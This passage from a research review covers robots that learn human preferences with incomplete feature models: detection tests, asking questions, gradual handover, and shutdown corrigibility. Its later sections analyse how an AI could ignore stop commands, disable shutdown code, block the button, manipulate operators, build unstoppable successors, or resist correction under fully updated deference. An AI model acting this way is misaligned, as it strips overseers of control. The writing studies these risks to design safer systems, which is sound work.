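Bobu and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 12 people. Each person guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's model contained the same three features as before: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. For each demonstration, the robot compared 19 sets of weights at nine noise levels between 0.01 and 100, using 1,500 sampled paths to represent what the person could have done instead.

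When participants were trying to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct weights with a low noise level. The other two passed too close to the laptop. The robot still found the correct weights from all 12 combined, although the most probable β rose to about 1, compared with 0.01 for one of the best demonstrations. When participants were trying to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model couldn't represent, the robot's belief spread across all the weights and settled on the highest noise levels. Combining the demonstrations made this pattern clearer.

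A push on the arm while it is moving has to be interpreted at once, and the joint update is too slow for that. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate the noise level from wasted effort. Let u be the person's push and u* the smallest push that would have changed the modelled features by the same amount. Then

β̂ = 2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) / k

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ sets how much the person is assumed to mind the effort. If she wants the cup closer to the table, she pushes straight down and wastes little. If she is trying to turn the cup upright, most of her push does nothing for the height of the cup, so to a robot that knows only about height it looks clumsy.

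A test of this estimate used pushes from another 12 people. The noise level was significantly lower when they corrected a feature the robot knew about (F(1,521) = 9.9, p = 0.0017, measured on the inverse of β). The values for known features varied widely because some people pushed more skilfully than others, so one clumsy push is weak evidence of a missing feature. Pushes about unknown features also changed the known ones substantially, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it.

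In the final study, 12 participants corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot's model contained the feature they were correcting. One version of the robot learned fully from every push. The other learned less from a push when a feature in its model was less likely to explain it. Regret measured the difference in features between the path the robot ended up with and the ideal path. The second version had significantly lower regret when the model lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001), and the two versions did not differ significantly when the model contained it (p = 0.9991).

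Participants also reported less unintended learning with the second version, but they did not rate it significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted. This is unsurprising, because a robot that detects that none of its hypotheses explains a push still hasn't learned that cups should stay upright.

### When a modelled feature explains the wrong thing

In another set of demonstrations, participants again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position. Some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred a low noise level and concluded that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their bodies, and their demonstrations gave high noise levels for every hypothesis. When Bobu and colleagues combined all 12 demonstrations, the robot's confidence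 stayed low overall, with the laptop hypothesis slightly ahead.

Luckily, the robot's teachers differed. If they had all passed clear of the laptop, the robot would have had an account of what they wanted that was consistent and fit the demonstrations but was false. More demonstrations from the same position would have made it more certain. The mistake would have become apparent only when someone moved the laptop.

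The robot that had only two paths and concluded that the person likes slow ones is in the same position. Her behaviour fits that hypothesis as well as it fits the truth, so the inferred β is her real noise level. The burn-in test doesn't help either, because each of the two paths is best under some weight on time.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) points out that pushing the robot's arm is a poor way to separate correlated features, because a single push changes many features at once. If the person instead moves an object while the robot's motion stays the same, only that object can explain her correction. This method still requires her to notice the problem first.

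### Mistakes that look like missing features

Detectors can also flag a problem when the model has every feature it needs. In the last of the four demonstration tasks, participants had to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot's model included that feature. It measured closeness by adding up the cup's distance from the table at every point along the path, so the ideal demonstration was to move the cup straight down to the table and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually. This looked more natural to them, but the model treated it as noisy. A single demonstration was not enough to identify the correct weights, but all 12 together were.

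Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong account of how people choose, because either one makes behaviour look noisier than it should. Repetition helps to rule out carelessness. At the best-fitting noise level, the person who ordered the detour ten times out of ten was choosing almost at random, but the probability of ten detours in a row would then be only about 1 in 40,000. Repetition can't rule out a systematic habit, though. A person who always names the most obvious path would look the same as one with a reason that the robot can't represent.

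The burn-in test has a similar problem. Suppose three options have a single feature with values −1, 0 and 1, the person gives that feature a weight of 1, and the robot's model is exactly right. At β = 2, she orders the middle option by mistake 31% of the time. Each such order fails a check, because no weight makes the middle option best. If the robot has to pass all ten checks, it will fail about 97% of the time and then obey her permanently, losing the 0.68 per round it could have gained by correcting her. At β = 0.25, she orders the middle option only 1.8% of the time, and the robot passes in about five cases out of six.

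This test can detect a missing feature only from dominated orders, which a person can also give by accident. The threshold 1 − ε therefore has to allow for the person's error rate, which the robot may not know. When obeying mistaken orders does little harm, a false alarm is less harmful than failing to detect a missing feature.

### Two actions the robot can't tell apart

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a failure that does not show up in the data. In each round, the person can order a better action or a worse one. Because of a programming error, the robot's model treats the two as one action, and whenever the robot decides to perform that action, it performs the worse one.

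During the burn-in, the person orders the better action every time. The robot records that she ordered the one action it knows about, finds that its model predicts this perfectly, and passes the test. From then on, it performs the worse action in every round, and the losses have no limit. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

Omitting a feature can produce the same confusion without any programming error. Suppose two paths each take 1 unit of time, but one passes close to the person and the other stays well clear of her. A robot that models only time can't distinguish them. If she orders the clear path, the robot records only that she chose a path taking 1 unit, which fits the hypothesis that she dislikes delay. Bobu and colleagues' method would also estimate a low noise level if she had turned down slower paths. This causes no problem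 while the robot follows the exact path she orders, but when it chooses a path itself, it has no reason to prefer the clear one.

Carey argues more broadly that a system which checks for some kinds of error is still unprotected against the others. The burn-in test assumes that the robot has correctly recorded the orders, the options and their features, and checks only whether some weights connect them.

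### Flexible models hide their own gaps

The number of features also limits what the burn-in test can detect. If a model's number of features is at least the number of actions minus one, every action is a corner of the convex hull, except in special cases such as ties. Whatever order the person gives, some set of weights then justifies it, so Õ₁ equals 1 regardless of what she cares about.

In Milli and colleagues' simulations, with ten actions per round, this happens from nine features upwards. For a robot that has nine of the ten true features it does little harm, since such a robot gains about 1.2 per round in the long run. But the features needn't be true ones. Compare two robots that each have only one of the ten true features:

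| Features in the model | Orders reproduced in the burn-in | Behaviour afterwards | Long-run A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 true | Little more than 20% | Obeys | 0 |
| 1 true and 8 irrelevant | 100% | Acts on its own estimate | −2.1 |

The first robot fails the test immediately and does no damage. The second passes, but it doesn't learn to ignore its extra features until long after the burn-in has ended.

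The paper's advice to err towards more features conflicts with its test for missing features, because the extra features that raise obedience early on also make the test useless.

Bobu and colleagues call the equivalent problem perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. A more expressive set of hypotheses is more likely to include one that explains a given demonstration reasonably well. The robot then mistakes the effect of a missing feature for slight noise. The only remedy they see is more data, and more varied data, so that a wrong hypothesis that fits some of it fails to fit the rest.

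For the burn-in test, a designer could offer more options per round than the features can accommodate, or judge several orders together. The number of orders needed depends on the number of options. With ten options per round, a model with 19 features can fail to fit as few as three orders. With only two, the same model can fit the first 19 orders even if the person chooses them by tossing a coin. Judging orders together also loses an advantage of the original test, which judges each order separately and so doesn't count it against the model when a slip makes two orders contradict each other.

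Ruling out implausible weights also makes the test more sensitive. In the two-path case, a robot whose weight on time must be negative can reproduce only the orders for the direct path, so it fails the test and stays obedient. This restriction lowered A to −0.62 without the test, but with the test A is 0.

### Newer tests

Statisticians have since developed formal tests for pairwise comparison data. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) tests whether any set of scores could have produced the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends this testing to a wider family of models, in which the probability of preferring one option to another is a fixed increasing function of the difference between their scores.

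Their test splits the comparisons into two halves. It fits the scores to the first half, then uses the second half to estimate the squared gap between the real win rates and the predicted ones. They simulate many datasets that follow the model and set the threshold for a suspicious gap at the value that only 5% of them exceed. If people compare every pair of n options k times, the smallest misfit that any test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons per pair.

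Makur and Singh applied the test to a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two chatbots. About 10% of random splits of the data exceeded the threshold for small groups of the most frequently compared chatbots, and about 60% did for 21 chatbots. A single score per chatbot therefore describes people's preferences well only when the group is small. The test doesn't show why. People may care about different things when they compare different chatbots, or they may favour whichever answer they see first.

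These tests also need more win rates than free differences between scores. Three options give three win rates and two free differences, which leaves one prediction to check. With two options there is nothing to check, since some pair of scores fits any win rate. In the earlier case where the direct path gets the higher score although it is worse for the person on average, the comparisons fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

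Detecting that a model lacks a feature is easier if the designer suspects which feature is missing. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) proposes a measure for comparing how well two ranking models fit the same data, and uses it to compare a full model with one that lacks a variable. This comparison requires someone to have thought of the variable and recorded it.

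The most recent detector for robots, described in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has a similar requirement. It relies on the observation that people can't attend to everything while demonstrating a task, so a feature varies more from one demonstration to the next when they neglect it than when they control it carefully. Because the amount of variation that signals neglect depends on the feature, the researchers first simulate demonstrations for every possible subset of features a person might attend to, and record how much each feature varies with and without attention. The robot then compares the real demonstrations with these records and picks the most probable set of neglected features.

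In simulation, a robot that used this method to decide what to ask about learned nearly as well as one that was told which features the person had neglected. But a wide spread is ambiguous. The model gives each feature a weight and a noise level, and the demonstrations depend only on the ratio of the two. That ratio can be close to zero either because the person doesn't care about the feature or because she cares but wasn't paying attention, so Merker and colleagues conclude that the robot has to ask her.

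This method finds poorly taught features that are already in the model, but it can't find one that nobody listed. Given the demonstrations in which people kept the cup away from their bodies, it might lead the robot to ask about distance from the laptop, which varied a good deal.

A language model can easily suggest a longer list of features, but the number of subsets to compare doubles with every feature added. Merker and colleagues therefore have a language model remove irrelevant features before the search begins. They instruct it to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect trouble from ignoring it, and to drop it if this is unclear. That is sensible for most people, but it would remove the features behind an unusual preference before the robot had looked for it.

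A wrong diagnosis can also make the robot perform worse. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot resets its beliefs about every feature it considers poorly taught. If it wrongly resets a feature the person taught well, it loses correct information and performs worse until her answers replace that information.

All of these detectors rely on traces that a feature leaves in a person's behavior, so they work only if the person has noticed the feature. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an example in which someone evaluates several pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. Her feedback then fits more than one reward function. If she had noticed the vulnerability, the ambiguity would have disappeared.

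## What to do once the model is in doubt

A robot that can't explain an order has to decide separately what to do now and whether to change its model of the person. When a person pushes the arm in Bobu and colleagues' experiments, it gives way under her hand however the robot interprets the push. If the robot learns nothing from the push, the arm returns to its old path as soon as she lets go, but if it does learn, it plans a new path and she can stop pushing.

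### Five responses to one order

The robot can discard the correction, which makes sense if the person slipped or knocked the arm by accident. Bobu and colleagues suggest this for some assistive tasks, where the robot works close to a person who corrects it occasionally. Their own robot learns less from a correction when a modelled feature is less likely to explain it. If that probability is 10%, the robot adjusts its weights about a tenth as much as usual.

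The robot can also obey an order without generalising from it, leaving its weights unchanged. This assumes that the person giving the order is right about this case for a reason the robot can't extend to other cases. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys this way permanently once it fails the burn-in test.

When a person and a robot are doing a task together, such as moving an object, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot stop and ask. This requires the person to be available and to know why she objected. The robot can instead act cautiously, which requires no answer from her, but it must then be able to tell a safe choice from a risky one without knowing what its model lacks. The robot can also learn a new feature. This assumes that the fault lies in the model's features and not in its account of how she chooses, and Bobu and colleagues' detector can't establish that.

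The cup example shows how much these assumptions matter. The robot models only time, knows that the person dislikes delay, and makes three trips. On the first, she orders the detour. On the second, she sits in the same place but is on the phone and gives no order. On the third, she sits far from both paths and again gives no order. The detour is the right path on the first two trips, and the direct path is right on the third. Each wrong path lowers her payoff by 1, each question lowers it by c, and teaching the robot about clearance lowers it by t. The cautious robot here repeats the last path she ordered.

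| Response | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 | Total loss | Total if her order was a slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Obey without generalising | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask every time | c | c | c | 3c | 3c |
| Repeat the ordered path | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Learn clearance | t | 0 | 0 | t | t |

The last column covers the case where she doesn't mind the cup coming close, so the direct path is always best, and where a request to teach the robot makes her notice her mistake. Discarding is then the best response, although it is the worst one if she had a reason. Obeying without generalising limits the damage from a slip to one trip. But if she had a reason, obeying this way fails again on every trip like the second, so she would lose 100 over a hundred such trips. If she taught the robot instead, she would lose t once.

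### Teaching a missing feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, gave people a way to teach a robot a feature its model lacks. When no modelled feature explains a person's correction, the robot asks for *feature traces*, in which the person moves its arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, she starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance.

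A neural network then learns to give every position a value between 0 and 1. The robot assumes that the feature decreases along each trace, so it can compare any two positions on a trace, and it treats each comparison as a noisily rational choice. Traces in the experiments averaged 39 positions, and a trace that long gives 741 comparisons. By default, the robot also assumes that the feature is close to 1 at the start of every trace and close to 0 at the end, so additional comparisons train the network to give similar values to all the starting points, and similar values to all the end points.

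The robot adds the new feature to its model with a weight of zero and goes back to the correction it couldn't explain. It updates only the weight of the feature that the correction changed most, by the step size α times the change in that feature. In the cup example, the detour adds 2 units of clearance and 1 of time, so the weight on clearance becomes 2α. The robot prefers the detour when that weight is above 0.5, so one correction is enough to change its choice if α is above 0.25.

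In tests on a real robot arm, an expert taught the robot one unknown feature in each of three tasks. Bobu and colleagues compared the learned reward with that of a neural network that learned the entire reward from demonstrations, which contained more data points than the traces. The robot's reward was closer to the true reward regardless of how much data the two methods had. Twelve people who had never used the method then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. The features they taught were somewhat less accurate than an expert's, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.0964), and far better than untrained features.

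These people all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who has just pushed a cup away may not have put her reason into words yet. Bobu and colleagues add that a feature such as comfort may be too abstract to show by moving an arm. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn from demonstrations before they start work. In that case, the person teaches every feature separately before she teaches how they combine, so she has to think of them all in advance.

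### Features proposed by a language model

A language model can take over part of this work, since it was trained on a great deal of text about what people object to. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ALGAE that gives a language model the path the robot would take, the path the person demonstrated and a description of the task. The language model names the feature most likely to explain the difference and writes code to measure it. The robot refits its weights, plans again and compares the new path with the demonstration. If the two paths still differ too much, the system prompts the language model for another feature.

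Peng and colleagues scored the resulting paths from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). With goals that weren't used in training, ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00 on three small grid worlds and 0.90 on a task where a robot arm had to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. But in these simulations, the system decided whether to stop by comparing paths on the true features. A robot in someone's home doesn't have those, so the person would have to judge whether the robot had understood.

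ALGAE can only add features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which starts from a spoken correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model first checks whether the existing features already cover the correction, and adds one if they don't. It then widens features that are too narrow, for example from laptops to all electronic devices, and removes any it classifies as irrelevant. FLEX uses the person's words only to learn which features matter, and still learns the weights from demonstrations.

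In the FLEX experiments, ALGAE scored a perfect 1.00 when the only fault was a missing feature, but 0.59 when the robot had the right feature and defined it too narrowly. FLEX scored consistently higher than the other methods, including one that asked the language model for a complete new feature list in a single step. Both systems used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, so a current one would probably do better.

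Removing features is the riskiest of the three edits. If the person complains about her laptop and the language model removes distance from her body as irrelevant, the robot's model of her preferences will lack a feature that still matters to her. Language models also propose what people in general care about, so they are most likely to miss an unusual preference unless she states it.

### Caution in unfamiliar situations

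Sometimes nobody is there to correct the robot. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, consider a robot whose designer has written down its reward function. She tested it on dirt and grass and never thought about lava, so the function says nothing sensible about lava. The robot therefore treats what she wrote as evidence of what she wants, and interprets it in light of the environment she had in mind:

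P(written weights | true weights θ) ∝ exp(θᵀφ̃/β)

Here φ̃ is the average feature total of the behaviour that the written weights produce in that environment, and β is how noisily she designs (the paper uses β for the inverse). Without lava in the test environment, every weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there. The weight she wrote for lava therefore gives the robot no information, and its belief about that weight stays as wide as its prior.

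To use this doubt, the robot draws a sample of plausible weights and picks the path whose worst reward across the sample is highest. It can't plan for the average weights, because averaging discards how much they vary. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sample.

The result of worst-case planning depends on where the designer sets the zero of each feature, as in the example where closeness replaced clearance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure every path against a reference point. In their tests, the average feature total from the training environment worked best. With that reference point, the robot falls back on what it did in training.

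This kind of caution would help a cup robot that records clearance but whose reward function ignores it. Suppose all paths in every test room stayed 2 units away from the person, and the robot still considers any weight on clearance between −1 and 1 possible. Compared with the path it took in testing, the direct path now gives up 2 units of clearance, which might reduce her reward by 2. The detour keeps the clearance but takes 1 more unit of time, which reduces her reward by only 1, so the robot takes the detour before anyone orders it to.

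The robot can do this only if its inputs contain some information about the missing feature. In the harder version of the experiment, it had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square, and lava covered 5% of the test map. It still avoided the lava when the designer's reward function used the raw measurements directly. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it labelled some lava as target. A robot that reduces each path to its travel time discards even more information, and worst-case planning won't help it.

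Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot this cautious also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect its uncertainty to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer.

### When is a question worth asking?

Let p be the probability that acting would be a mistake, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of a question. If the person always answers correctly, the robot should ask when

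pL > c

With p = 0.2, L = 1 and c = 0.1, the cup robot should ask. If she answers correctly only with probability q, and wrongly forbidding a good action loses G, the condition becomes

pqL − (1 − p)(1 − q)G > c

At q = 0.88 and G = 1 the left side falls to 0.08, and the question is no longer worth asking.

L is larger when a mistake can't be undone. Suppose the robot has a hundred more trips to make. If it takes the direct path once and she objects, the mistake loses her 1, and the robot learns what it would have learned by asking. If it installs a rail along the direct path for all future trips, the mistake loses her 100. With reliable answers and c = 0.1, the robot should ask when p is above 10% if L = 1, and when p is above 0.1% if L = 100.

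The robot can't take p from the model it doubts, because a model that includes only time gives the mistake zero probability. The designer might instead estimate p by counting how often the person turned out to have a reason for past orders that the model explained badly. L can be set to the limit on what omitted features could be worth. Neither number will be precise, but this hardly matters when the action is irreversible, because the threshold is then so low that almost any real doubt exceeds it.

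What the robot asks also matters. "Why not this path?" is worth asking even if it takes her several times as long to answer as "Is this path all right?", because her answer could apply to every trip instead of just one. In Merker and colleagues' *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot describes in words the preferences it has inferred and asks for new demonstrations of the features it has learned badly. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses comparisons between paths for the same purpose. Neither method can find a feature that nobody listed, so the robot has to ask an open question to learn about clearance.

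### Handing over gradually

Milli and colleagues suggest a mixed policy in which the robot obeys in round n with probability cₙ and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best. If cₙ starts high and declines to zero, the robot mostly obeys while it has little information, and its autonomy advantage A still reaches the maximum. The burn-in is the special case in which cₙ is 1 for a fixed number of rounds and then drops to 0.

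That result assumes the robot's model has the right features. A robot that obeys with probability c has an advantage of (1 − c)A. For the simulated robot with one true feature out of ten, A was −2.1 in the long run. Obeying half the time halves that loss, but as c falls to zero, the full loss returns.

Mixing doesn't work as a hedge either. Suppose the designer thinks the robot either has that defect or has the right model, with an A of +1.4. Expected reward is highest when the robot always obeys if the chance of the defect is above 40%, and when it never obeys blindly if the chance is below 40%. A value of c in between is never better than both extremes, so only evidence that arrives along the way can justify lowering c gradually.

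The robot can collect that evidence without disobeying. Each time it obeys an order it would have overruled, it can record the disagreement, and the person can later say whether she had a reason or slipped. In the cup example, overruling a slip gains 1 and overruling a good order loses 1, so c should stop declining if she had a reason in more than half of the disagreements. If overruling a good order can cause an irreversible loss of 20, c should stop declining once she had a reason in more than about 5%.

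These proportions will differ between kinds of task. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) approach the same question from the person's side, asking when she should delegate to a system that may not share her values. They prove that delegating every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment, while delegating a particular kind of decision can be rational even if the system is noticeably misaligned.

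In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. On her own, she does best by always opening it, which earns her 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong values before he decides. If he shared her values, delegating to him would earn her 2.33 on average. But he is equally likely to value every payoff at 4 more or 3 less than she does, which lowers her average from delegating to 1.92, so she should decide for herself. If his values were a little closer to hers, his extra information would make delegating worthwhile. By the same reasoning, the cup robot might choose its own path in an empty room long before it does so near people. Herrmann and colleagues add that people can learn what to delegate by trial and error when little is at stake, but are less able to as the stakes rise.

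Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, distinguish handovers that should become less frequent over time from those that shouldn't. Their agent maximises reward but sometimes passes control to a *mentor*, a trusted person or AI system. Some handovers happen at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. The agent learns from the mentor's choices during these random handovers, and needs fewer of them as it learns.

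The other trigger stays on permanently. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. Long experience of good rewards makes −L seem unlikely in familiar situations, but the agent can't rule it out in a new one, so it predicts a lower value for its own plan. If that value is −1 or below, the agent hands over to the mentor. With L = 100, a 2% chance of receiving −L from then on is enough. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent will never cause an event of a given kind that a short program can recognise before a mentor has caused one. The mentor needs to know something safe to do, but doesn't have to recognise every catastrophe.

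The agent in the proof is not computable, and it gives up harmless new actions along with dangerous ones. It also observes its reward at every step, which a robot learning from orders does not. The most important problem for omitted features is that novelty triggers deferral, so a robot that has carried cups past the same person on the direct path for a year would keep control because it has seen nothing new.

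## Stop commands that do not depend on the preference model

Deferring in unfamiliar situations and testing how well the model fits both work only if the robot notices that something is wrong. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant to work when all other safeguards have failed, for instance when the system is already ignoring its operators. A system that consults its preference model before obeying the button can't be relied on to shut down when that model is wrong.

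### A sign error that no order can correct

In Carey's game, a person orders either a safe action or a risky one, and the robot then chooses between them. The safe action is worth 1 to her. The risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ stands for her preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its value is 2 or −50. Only she knows θ, but the robot treats her orders as good evidence of it because it assumes that she errs less than 1% of the time. With probability 0.1, however, a programming error has reversed a sign, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

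With the error, the risky action looks better to the robot than the safe one at both values of θ. The robot may learn the correct value from her order, but it will take the risky action either way. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of cases, and a loss of 50 in those cases contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the other cases can't make up for this loss, whatever she orders.

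Letting her order a shutdown partway through the risky action doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot still expects 2 or 54 from carrying on, so it would ignore the order.

Carey then hard-codes the stop, so that the robot shuts down whenever she tells it to and uses its preference model only for other decisions. She can now order the safe action every time and stop the robot if it starts on the risky one. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one 0, so the expected value is 0.9. She does better still if she orders the risky action when she knows it is good for her:

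| θ | Robot's reward function | Probability | Value without a stop | Value with a hard-coded stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | 45% | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | Sign error | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | Correct | 45% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Sign error | 5% | −50 | 0 |
| Average | | | −1.05 | 1.45 |

The stop adds 2.5, all from the case where the robot would have done serious harm. Nobody has to know what is wrong with the robot's model. Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount rate can cause similar failures. An omitted feature can too. If the cup robot always stops when told to, the person can protect herself even though its model doesn't include clearance.

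### Routes around the button

Hard-coding the robot's response to a stop command doesn't control what it does before the command. Suppose another route leads to the risky outcome without giving the person a chance to stop the robot. The faulty robot takes that route because it expects her to order a shutdown by mistake now and then, and the result is again −2.5. A capable system may have many such routes. It could disable the shutdown code, block the button, talk its operators out of pressing it, or build another system that has no button.

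In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set out what it would take to close these routes. Their definition of corrigibility also includes honesty and maintaining safety equipment. For shutdown alone, they look for an objective that makes the system shut down when someone presses the button, gives it no incentive to prevent or cause a press, and makes it build only successors that also obey the button. Otherwise, the system should pursue its normal goal.

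Soares and colleagues prove that rewarding the system for shutting down can fail to meet these conditions, because too small a reward gives it a reason to prevent a press of the button and too large a reward gives it a reason to cause one. Suppose the task is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the probability of a press is 20%. The system can make a press impossible, but doing so lowers the value of the task to 9. It will do so if the reward for shutting down is below 5. If it could instead raise the probability of a press to 60%, with the same loss of value, it would do so when the reward is above 11. The safe range is therefore between 5 and 11, but it shrinks to between 9.5 and 10.1 if manipulation lowers the value of the task by only 0.1.

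A reward of exactly 10 is safe however little the system loses by manipulation, provided that avoiding the stop brings no gain of its own. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) develops this idea from the example of a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. An AI that is indifferent to being stopped has no reason to overpower the guard. Carey points out that avoiding the stop may bring a slight gain, for example because the system can put the button's hardware to another use. If removing the button raises the value of the task by 0.1, the system removes it even when the reward is 10.

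Continuously adjusting the reward to keep the system exactly indifferent leaves it with no preferred action. If the person broke the ties, the system would have to defer whenever its choice affected the chance of a shutdown, so there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

Carey and Everitt note that an indifferent system also has no reason to maintain equipment it needs only for shutting down. In a refinement called causal indifference, the system prepares both for being stopped and for not being stopped, but ignores its own influence on which happens. This gives it a reason to keep its successors stoppable, but not to keep the person properly informed. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, the system's task happens to reward manipulating the person, so the system manipulates her, obeys the resulting distorted instruction, and leaves her worse off than if it had always shut down.

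Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deception, because the system would still have a reason to mislead its programmers and would look for ways the penalty didn't cover. Carey suggests a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that checks for stop commands and can override everything else. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it, even if its reward function, prior and list of actions are wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't supply one.

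### Fully updated deference

Soares and colleagues doubted in 2015 that designers could replace a separate stop command by making a system so uncertain about its goal that it welcomes correction. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and plan to express their dissatisfaction if it behaves badly. The system would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

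Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this objection, which comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose an AI considers three utility functions equally likely. It starts to pursue the first, but its programmers reach for the off switch, so it concludes that the second or the third must be correct. To use invented numbers, a compromise between those two would score 50 under either, while people who took over after a shutdown would score 60, because they know which is correct. Shutting down is then better than compromising.

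But the AI can also avoid the shutdown, learn from people which function is correct, and then pursue that function itself. If it expects to achieve 95 this way, after allowing for the time it spends learning, it should resist. Once it has learned all it can, letting people decide has no further value to it, so an AI that foresees this has a reason to resist from the start.

Making the AI believe that it can't learn any more doesn't solve the problem. The AI defers only because it thinks people act on the correct function, which implies that it can learn the function by watching them. Giving the AI uncertainty that no observation could resolve doesn't help either. The AI then does what is best on average across the remaining possibilities, as a posterior-mean robot does, and behaves as though its goal were fixed. It would also resist any change to its learning rules.

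If one of the three functions is correct, the AI doesn't need to defer, and its resistance gets people 95 instead of 60. But the AI would make the same calculation if all three functions left out something people care about, and then the 95 would be wrong.

Stuart Russell answered Yudkowsky in an exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that an AI should start from a weak prior and grow more certain only gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. It could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave every better goal zero probability. Even if the prior excluded the true utility function, the AI might pursue a substitute that gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve without its help.

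Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops learning when it expects that further evidence won't be worth the effort of collecting, which can happen while it is still uncertain. If its rules for learning about people contain an error, it will pursue the wrong goal and won't let anyone correct the rules.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that the dispute depends on whether the AI's model of human preferences could be wrong in a way that evidence can't correct. Omitting a feature is an error of this kind. Russell's 99.9% also describes the outcome of the AI's plan, which is a demanding standard. A model that captures nearly everything people care about can still fall short of that standard, because a strong optimiser may minimise whatever the model omits.

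Another reply is to design the robot so that evidence can't remove all its doubt about a plan, but the person's decision can still help it judge the plan. The robot with the coarsened posterior at α = 20 never became more than 73% confident in its plan, so it was always worth waiting for a person who was right 88% of the time. Such a robot also gains little by avoiding a stop to keep learning, since further orders would barely change its beliefs. But as before, this works only if the plan is harmful under at least one hypothesis in the model.

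### What human control requires

Carey and Everitt list three conditions that a person and a system must meet for a stop command to protect her. The system must be *obedient*, shutting down whenever she asks. The person must be *vigilant*, asking for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, stopping would be better for her on average than continuing. The system must also be *cautious*, meaning that a shutdown would leave her no worse off than a neutral level, which they set at 0.

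Together, these conditions guarantee that the system does her no harm on average. Whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, she asks the system to stop and it does. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good. She therefore does at least as well as if the system always stopped, which is worth at least 0. Without the condition on caution, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

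Obedience matters even when a system understands its user's preferences perfectly. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user's request and then does the opposite of what the user says. Because it has worked out what the user wants, it still shuts down at the right times. But if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's behaviour is worth −1 to the user, whereas shutting down would have been worth 0. Carey and Everitt prove that a system's obedience and its users' vigilance keep people in control when they change their minds, provided the change doesn't make them less vigilant.

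The conditions still allow some manipulation. A system might cure cancer while manipulating the person into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person would let it continue because the benefits outweighed the harm.

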